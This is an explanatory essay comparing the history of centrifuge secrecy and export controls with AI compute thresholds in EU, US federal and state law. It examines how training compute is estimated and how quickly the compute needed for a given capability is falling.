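The United States began trying to restrict access to centrifuges before the machines were very useful. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how Brazil tried to buy three from a West German firm in 1954. The United States, then one of the powers occupying West Germany, got the sale blocked, but Brazil obtained the machines a few years later.

In 1960 the United States asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their new centrifuge research, and by early 1961 all three were doing so. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying", and he expected secrecy and export controls to work only "for a while".

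British officials saw that secrecy's main weakness was how much scientists had already published. A country could use that work to build inefficient centrifuges that would still make HEU, so the governments could hide only later improvements. A weapons program could manage without those improvements because, unlike a company selling reactor fuel, it doesn't need the best method.

Access to centrifuge information was tightly restricted. By late 1966, only 495 Americans had ever held clearance for it, compared with 20,000 for diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. In revised estimates from 1964, Union Carbide estimated that a highly industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant on its own, but five if it had some knowledge of American work. For a less industrial country, the figures were about nine and seven. By these estimates, secrecy delayed any one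 country trying to build a plant by two or three years.

Centrifuge enrichment stayed in a handful of countries until the mid-1970s, because few others were trying to develop it. Four governments had kept the technology secret for about 15 years when A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs from the Dutch plant of Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment consortium. Pakistan used them to build a secret plant at Kahuta, and Khan later supplied Iran and North Korea. All three countries now enrich uranium with machines descended from Urenco's.

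Khan needed equipment as well as designs, and export controls should have stopped him from getting it. But his buyers also sought ordinary industrial goods that would do the job, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt its list of such goods until 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's program and long after Pakistan had built Kahuta. The National Security Archive describes American attempts to slow Pakistan's program as half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first.

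Lists can also become outdated because no one updates them. The Additional Protocol lists equipment that states must tell the IAEA about when they export it, and the agency's board can amend the list without asking every state to agree again. Acton found that by 2016, almost two decades after adopting the protocol, the board had not considered a proposal to update the list.

Kemp (2014) concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state can now build basic 1960s-type centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programs and told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal resources.

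Kemp argues that weapons material became easier to make because countries got better at manufacturing, rather than because the centrifuge advanced. Manufacturing that was state of the art in the 1950s became routine, so building centrifuges would have become easier even if nobody had improved the design further.

Acton is less pessimistic about controls and estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars. Only 14 states operated enrichment plants in 2016, although about 110 could make some of the non-nuclear components that nuclear facilities use. Kemp estimates that a small plant could cost as little as $20 million, but that figure excludes the research behind it.

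The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because controls on technology delayed countries, and most of those that got past the controls had decided they did not want a bomb. Kemp concedes that controls can make things harder for a state that runs research badly, as Libya did. Most of the states that mastered centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon, which Kemp attributes to their alliances, their trade and a widespread view that responsible countries do without nuclear weapons.

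### How the speeds compare

The switch to centrifuges took decades. Diffusion was running by 1945, industry began using centrifuges in the 1960s, and the last diffusion plant, at Paducah, closed in 2013. A fiftyfold saving averages about 22% a year over 20 years, or about 6% a year over the 68 years from 1945 to 2013.

Centrifuges also improved. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *tracking the technology*, Urenco's partners started with machines that delivered 1 SWU a year or less and had machines approaching 100 by 2004. If that increase took the 33 years from Urenco's founding in 1971, output per machine grew about 15% a year.

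Algorithmic efficiency in AI improves far faster. At sixfold a year, which is towards the low end of the range that Barnett cites, it gains a factor of 50 in about 2.2 years:

log 50 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.2

With the lower figure of twentyfold for centrifuges, the time falls only to 1.7 years. Even at threefold a year, the bottom of Barnett's range, a fiftyfold gain takes about three and a half years.

The comparison is rough, since it sets a single change of method against a continuing trend. A country that acquired centrifuges got the whole saving at once, so from an inspector's point of view the nuclear change could be very sudden. But it happened once, and governments then had decades to adapt to it. They used much of that time badly. The delay of two or three years that Union Carbide's figures imply was useful when the technology moved slowly. At sixfold a year, required compute falls by a factor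 of 36 in two years and 216 in three. (Restrictions on AI research might slow the rate itself, which is a separate question.)

### Whether AI has a floor

Better enrichment technology cannot reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs. To obtain 25 kg of uranium-235, a state must start with at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, even if it wastes none. Acton also points out that the quantity of each isotope is conserved outside a reactor, so the amount of uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant must equal the amount leaving it. Inspectors can compare the two amounts without knowing anything about the machines. They can also monitor uranium before it reaches a plant, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal extended IAEA monitoring to mines for the first time.

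AI has no known equivalent to this fixed minimum amount of material. Some minimum amount of computation must exist, because a model cannot learn anything from zero operations, but nobody has shown what it is for any capability that worries governments. Computer scientists can prove such minimums for some exactly defined tasks. For example, any method that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time needs at least a certain number of comparisons. But the ability to help a novice make a weapon has no exact definition, and a developer can reach it with different data, methods or kinds of model.

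The physical limits on computing apply to the energy each operation takes, not to the number of operations a skill requires. There is some reason to think the minimum number is well below what developers use now. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model, although they start with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

A legislature that sets a compute threshold therefore cannot tell whether the required compute will level off soon or keep falling for many years.

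## What the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds count and trigger

Legislators had to set a compute threshold without knowing how much compute a dangerous model needs. The EU chose 10^25 operations, while a US presidential order and later three state laws used 10^26. In the EU, exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest, and in the American states it mostly creates duties to publish and report. None of these rules makes a model illegal just because it is large.

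### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can work out training compute from the model or from the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods.

The first formula is for a dense language model, in which every parameter helps to process every token (a word or part of a word):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations. A model with 100 billion parameters and about 17 trillion training tokens therefore lands on the European threshold:

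6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25

To reach 10^26, its developer could use ten times as many tokens, or roughly triple both the tokens and the parameters.

Many large models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, and the formula counts only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations.

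The second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. A chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's rated speed, completes 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour.

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 7 million | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | About 70 million | 289 days | 29 days |

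The achieved speed is the hardest of these figures for an outsider to know. If a cloud company's records show 5 million hours of H100 use by a customer, the customer performed about 7 × 10^24 operations at 40% of rated speed or 1.1 × 10^25 at 60%, so the records alone would not show whether the model had crossed the European threshold.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25. Heim and Koessler do not think the exact method matters much, because the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. At that rate, compute grows 30% in a little over two months.

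### Which stages of training count

The AI Act counts computation "cumulatively", and its preamble includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. The Commission excludes several other uses, such as failed experiments.

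California's law counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the developer rewards the better attempts.) If a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the model. Pre-training alone would have left it below the 10^26 threshold.

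Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pre-training compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that developers fine-tune models so often that they would have to keep recalculating. The second argument is weaker now, because later stages take up far more of the total than they did in 2024. The legislators' broader count seems better, even though it is harder to apply.

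### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The AI Act's most demanding rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as the European Commission publishes it with amendments to July 2026, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

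The company that puts a model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the company learns that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, so the notice may be due before the model is trained. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

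A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it sends the notice. *Article 52*, in the same official text, requires the provider to show that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit test results or forecasts of them. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must manage. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

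The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. Suppose a company trains a model in 2027 with 2 × 10^25 operations and it performs as well as the best model of 2023. The company could argue that its model is now far from the most advanced and should be exempt, even though a model with the same abilities would have counted as high-impact in 2023. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions that society may adapt to more advanced models, which would justify some relaxation, but a model's rank does not show whether society has adapted.

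The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. Designation is the Act's main protection against a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but it works only if someone notices the model.

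These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission could therefore keep a model off the European market for breaking the rules, but not merely for crossing 10^25 FLOP.

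### The lower line at 10^23 and the rule for modified models

The Act also places lighter duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose no systemic risk. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act does not say exactly which models are general-purpose, so the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, speech, images or video.

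The 10^23 figure is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while a versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be. For this test, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

The Act's preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission looked at eight models of about that size and found that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft figure was 10^22. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that several of its original examples, which universities and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

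Companies often further train someone else's model. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Above that cutoff, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission.

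The Commission admits that few modifications are currently this large. It chose a third because it expects that much training to change a model significantly, but much smaller amounts can too. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If fine-tuning uses 1% of the original run's compute, a company could make a model considerably more capable and remain far below the one-third threshold.

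The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

### The American order of 2023

The United States set a compute threshold before the EU did, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. The order required companies to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

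For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. A specialised model might help someone design a pathogen even if it took little compute to train. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, whatever their owners used them for. At full rated speed, a cluster of that size would complete 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

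President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. A newer federal order on frontier models contains no compute figure and leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law firm describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as effectively a national framework.

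### Three state laws at 10^26

California's legislature passed its first bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Department of Technology, SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because the law counts integer operations too, developers cannot avoid it by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

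The law distinguishes developers by revenue. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) explains that every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk. A "large" frontier developer, whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

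The revenue test spares small companies, but it does not measure danger. If a chip-hour costs $2, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could pay for that and still avoid the heavier duties.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two figures. The amended version dates from 27 March 2026 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July with a law that also shares California's thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but many of its duties start in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Among these is an annual audit by an independent firm, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)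 calls the first such requirement in the country.

Illinois also comes closest to a ban. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the company does not have to show that its model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the rule.

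| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Training that counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with a duty to notify | All stages that add to capability | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | Indication that a model is general-purpose | Compute that directly updates parameters | In use, but not binding |
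| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Reporting duty | Not specified | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Reporting duty, plus a risk plan for large developers | Original run and later modifications | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar to California, plus audits and a ban on operating without a filed statement | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

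### Why legislators chose these numbers

In 2023, the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered only the largest models. The first model in Epoch AI's count at or above that level is OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, which Epoch estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The American threshold of 10^26 was higher than the training compute of any model then known, so it applied only to the next generation.

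The Commission chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models, according to its questions and answers. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at 10^25 operations, or at 10^26. If the largest models of 2023 had been trained with a tenth of the compute, legislators would probably have chosen lower thresholds, even though any given amount of compute would have been just as dangerous. The IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium, by contrast, began as an estimate of the amount needed for one explosive device.

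A threshold set relative to the largest current models soon falls behind them. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs become ten times bigger in about 20 months. The 10^25 FLOP threshold was meant for a few exceptional models, but Rijo reports that by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models above it, from 12 developers.

The biological threshold in the American order is a partial exception. The order set it far below the general threshold because of what biological models might do rather than their size. But it was still a round number, and no published test showed that danger begins there.

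### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the fullest early case for these thresholds in 2024. They argued that most AI models cannot cause large-scale harm and regulators cannot examine them all, so regulators need a simple test that picks out a small group early enough for closer review. Their argument does not depend on 10^25 or 10^26 being the point at which danger begins.

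Compute suits this purpose because a developer knows it before training begins, unlike test results or the number of users. It also tracks training cost, so a high threshold excludes most universities and small companies without needing an explicit exemption.

In this view, a compute threshold should give regulators visibility into the models most likely to cause large-scale harm, and it should make the companies that build them spend enough on understanding the risks. Regulators can also require precautions above the threshold, as long as they can drop any that tests show to be unnecessary. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules should not depend on compute.

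The argument works best when a false alarm places little burden on the developer. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to send a notice and run some tests, while a dangerous model that stays below it may go unexamined. That difference favours a low threshold, but each reduction brings in more developers with less money and gives regulators more notices to read.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds, which is to act as a filter, and that a filter can be useful without measuring risk accurately. This answers the complaint about accuracy well but is weaker on obsolescence, because the filter fails if dangerous models can be trained with less compute than the threshold.

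The EU's rules fit the filter argument fairly well, because a provider can contest the classification of a model above the threshold and the Commission can add a model below it. The California and Illinois definitions allow neither. A model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model even if it is harmless, and officials cannot add one below that threshold. Illinois only encourages frontier developers to report critical incidents involving their smaller models.

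The state laws first screen models by compute, then require a closer assessment based on capabilities. Large developers must say in their published plans how they will judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so in practice the legislature sets the compute threshold and each company sets its own capability thresholds. A developer's legal duty to make those assessments covers only its models above 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that, according to the December disclosure by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

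## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on how fast required compute falls. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

operations after t years. A tenfold fall, which is the distance between the American and European thresholds, takes 1 ÷ log₁₀ g years.

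| Improvement per year | Time for required compute to halve | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | What 10^26 becomes after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months | 10^23 |
| 16 times | 3 months | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 2 months | Under 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

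If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixtyfold a year for three years, a single A100 chip could train the equivalent of a 10^26-operation model in two and a half weeks. Nobody has observed that rate for so long, and no rate is guaranteed to stay constant. But even the threefold yearly fall in the top row is awkward for a legislature, because it would reduce the required compute from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about the time between President Biden's order of October 2023 and the start of California's law in January 2026.

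### Two statistical estimates

The best-known estimate, a fall by a factor of three each year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a wide 95% confidence interval, calculated on updated data, of a factor of 1.5 to 64 each year.

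That estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because it stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) produced a newer one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first had to deal with how quickly benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, stop being useful. A test hard enough for this year's models can't be used to compare those of five years ago, which all score close to zero.

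They solved this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 test results. In the simplest case, a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from enough other models link the benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability score it keeps up to date.

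The next step was to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To find k, the researchers looked at families of models that a developer had built with the same methods in different sizes. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute saving that has the same effect as this rise is

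g = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The leading models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year in total. By this estimate, better methods accounted for a little over half of that progress and would have kept scores rising even if nobody had used more compute.

The weak point is k, which comes from only 12 models, four in each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The first generation gives an improvement by a factor of 5 a year, the second a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. Extra compute seemed to add less capability in Llama 3.1, so the formula attributes more of the overall progress to methods. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 result less, but had no strong reason to drop it. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals run from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 a year.

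The researchers also tried a more direct check that doesn't need a value for k. They picked a capability level, found models that had reached it with less and less compute, and measured how fast the required compute fell. The estimates ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The researchers considered this method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

### Catching up with an existing model

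*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) uses the direct method for its main estimate. Scher saw little reason to prefer an estimate that depends on 12 Llama models over one that uses more data.

Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released between 2023 and 2025, and the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. At the median level, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. The average across levels, weighted by how much Scher trusted each one, was a factor of 57, which Scher rounds to 60.

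Scher's weighted average falls from 57 to about 25 without one level, a score of 45. The line at that level runs through six models released within seven months and implies an improvement of 30,000 times a year, which can't be a real trend. Such outliers barely affect the median of 16, so it is the better summary of the data.

Even the median rate of decline may be too high. The data contains few weak models from before 2023, so GPT-4 counts as the first model to pass each of the four lowest levels. Smaller models had probably passed at least the lowest level earlier, but nobody has a good estimate of their compute. A trend line that starts from GPT-4's compute therefore starts too high and falls too steeply.

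In the comments on Scher's post, a critic argued that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher recalculated without them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the figures were too high, partly because companies increasingly train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Both then forecast how much the compute needed for one particular score would fall between September 2025 and September 2026. Their forecasts were closer than the argument suggested, with Scher predicting a factor of about 20 and the critic about 13.

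Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on tests. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 40-fold a year. But the newer model produces long chains of reasoning before it answers, and Scher notes that it costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

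### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's essay collects the main estimates and adds Ho's best guess, which is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year once post-training is included. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

| Estimate | Main data | Central rate per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
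| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 38 benchmarks and three Llama families | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct check | Falling compute at fixed capability | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher | Falling compute at fixed scores, 2023–2025 | 16 times (median) or 57 (weighted average) | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
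| Epoch AI's essay | All of the above, plus judgement | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher estimates how quickly other developers can match a capability after someone has reached it. The main Rosetta Stone estimate measures the contribution of better methods to the most capable models. Catching up is probably faster, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable, may have read how the leader did it, and can use the leader's model to train its own.

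Both rates matter to a regulator. If a model trained with 10^26 operations turns out to be dangerous, the catch-up rate determines how soon someone can build its equal with 10^25. The frontier rate determines how capable a new model trained just below the threshold can be. Threshold debates are mostly about catch-up, so the higher estimates deserve more weight in them than they usually get.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, widens the gap between the two rates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability and took about 3% of the compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also doesn't reduce the compute needed to advance the frontier, because someone must train the teacher before a distilled model can approach its abilities.

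Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher kept them in, arguing that developers will use existing models to train new ones. Scher's approach is the right one for a threshold, since learning from a high-compute model doesn't make a low-compute model any less dangerous. In practice, distilled models can only be partly excluded, because companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Every dataset therefore probably contains some. Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included the distilled models they knew about.

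The estimated rate also depends on the benchmark. The index that Scher used gives a lot of weight to tasks that require using software tools over many steps. Few developers trained models for such tasks in 2023, so the older models look worse on it than they did on the tests of their own time. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. None of these benchmarks directly measures the dangerous capabilities that the thresholds are meant to catch. The compute needed to help a novice make a pathogen could be falling faster or more slowly than the compute needed to pass a mathematics test.

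Statistical models have problems too. Ho admits to assuming in an earlier paper that all companies had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill, one of the economists in the table's second row, argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Several rough checks give similar rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three estimates that nearly agree: the eight-month halving time, a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a study of AI prices that found about 3 times a year. But the price study measured the cost of running models, not training them, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI's essay has a more relevant comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better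 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which suggests an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

Given this evidence, it is reasonable to plan for the compute needed to match an existing capability to fall 10-fold a year, with 3-fold as a cautious lower case. If a legislature assumes 3-fold and the true rate is 10-fold, its estimate of the required compute will be about 37 times too high after three years.

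### Improvements that only help at large scale

There is also evidence that better methods help a small developer less than a large one, a difference that a single rate leaves out. In November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues published *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. They trained both with different amounts of compute and calculated how much compute the transformer saved.

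According to Epoch AI's essay, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to 10^23 operations gives a combined compute saving of more than 20,000 times. Most of that saving comes from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Most of the other improvements tested added little at any scale.

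This changes what a rate like 6 or 10 times a year means. The new models in these comparisons usually had far more compute than the old ones, so part of the measured improvement may come from applying an old idea at a larger scale. A group with a small cluster cannot get that part of the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues' own figure works out at 2.23 times a year for training runs of about 10^23 operations, which is well below most of the estimates in the table, and it would be lower for smaller runs.

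It also suggests that the fall in required compute may slow down by itself. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 operations, and a new method brings that down to 10^25. The next method of the same kind is applied to a smaller run, where it cuts compute by a smaller factor. The formula C₀ ÷ g^t, which keeps g constant, would then give too early a date for when a dangerous capability comes within reach of a small cluster.

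The evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than about 10^18 operations, so the estimate for 10^23 relies on extrapolating their curves by five orders of magnitude. Their experiments did not include post-training, and their estimate of how much better data helps comes from other studies.

How much scale dependence distorts a measured rate depends on how the rate was measured. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) works through this with invented numbers. The paper addresses a different question, whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves very quickly without more chips, but its method applies here too.

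Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Its researchers estimate that 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. They report an improvement of 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3 times.

Part of that improvement comes from the larger run. To remove this effect, the company can train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 operations, then estimate how many operations the 2025 methods would have needed to match it. If they would have needed 2.5 × 10^25, the improvement at constant compute is 2.5 times.

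Davidson thinks AI companies probably compare methods every few months, when their compute has grown only a little, so the distortion is modest, as in this example, but it becomes serious over long periods. In another of Davidson's examples, a design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Someone who first measured the design after years of growth in compute would find the factor of 4 and might credit all of it to the year the design was invented.

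A regulator needs a third number, which is how much compute the 2026 methods need to match the 2025 model. That run is smaller than 10^25, so if smaller runs save less, the saving must be below 2.5 times. If it shrinks at the same pace as between Davidson's two measurements, it is about 2.1 times. The company's reported 3.3 would then overstate how fast the compute needed for the old capability was falling, and a regulator who applied it for three years would be wrong by a factor of nearly four.

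Estimates that leave out distillation and post-training understate how fast others can catch up, while estimates that compare models of very different sizes overstate how much a small developer gains.

### Better data or better models

Algorithms alone are unlikely to improve efficiency tenfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between the releases of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. The differences between their designs are too small to explain a gain that large.

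Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers have mainly improved their training data. Early models learned from raw web pages, while newer ones learn from text that developers have filtered, rewritten or generated for the skills they want. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but says nobody cares about that knowledge. Developers also spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

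Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, using a public recipe for building a model and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the earliest text was a collection of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 the public collections covered far more of the web, and their makers had trained software to select the text that improved models most.

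Patel and Han then trained models on combinations such as an old recipe with new data, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements worked mostly independently, so a developer could benefit from newer data without changing the model.

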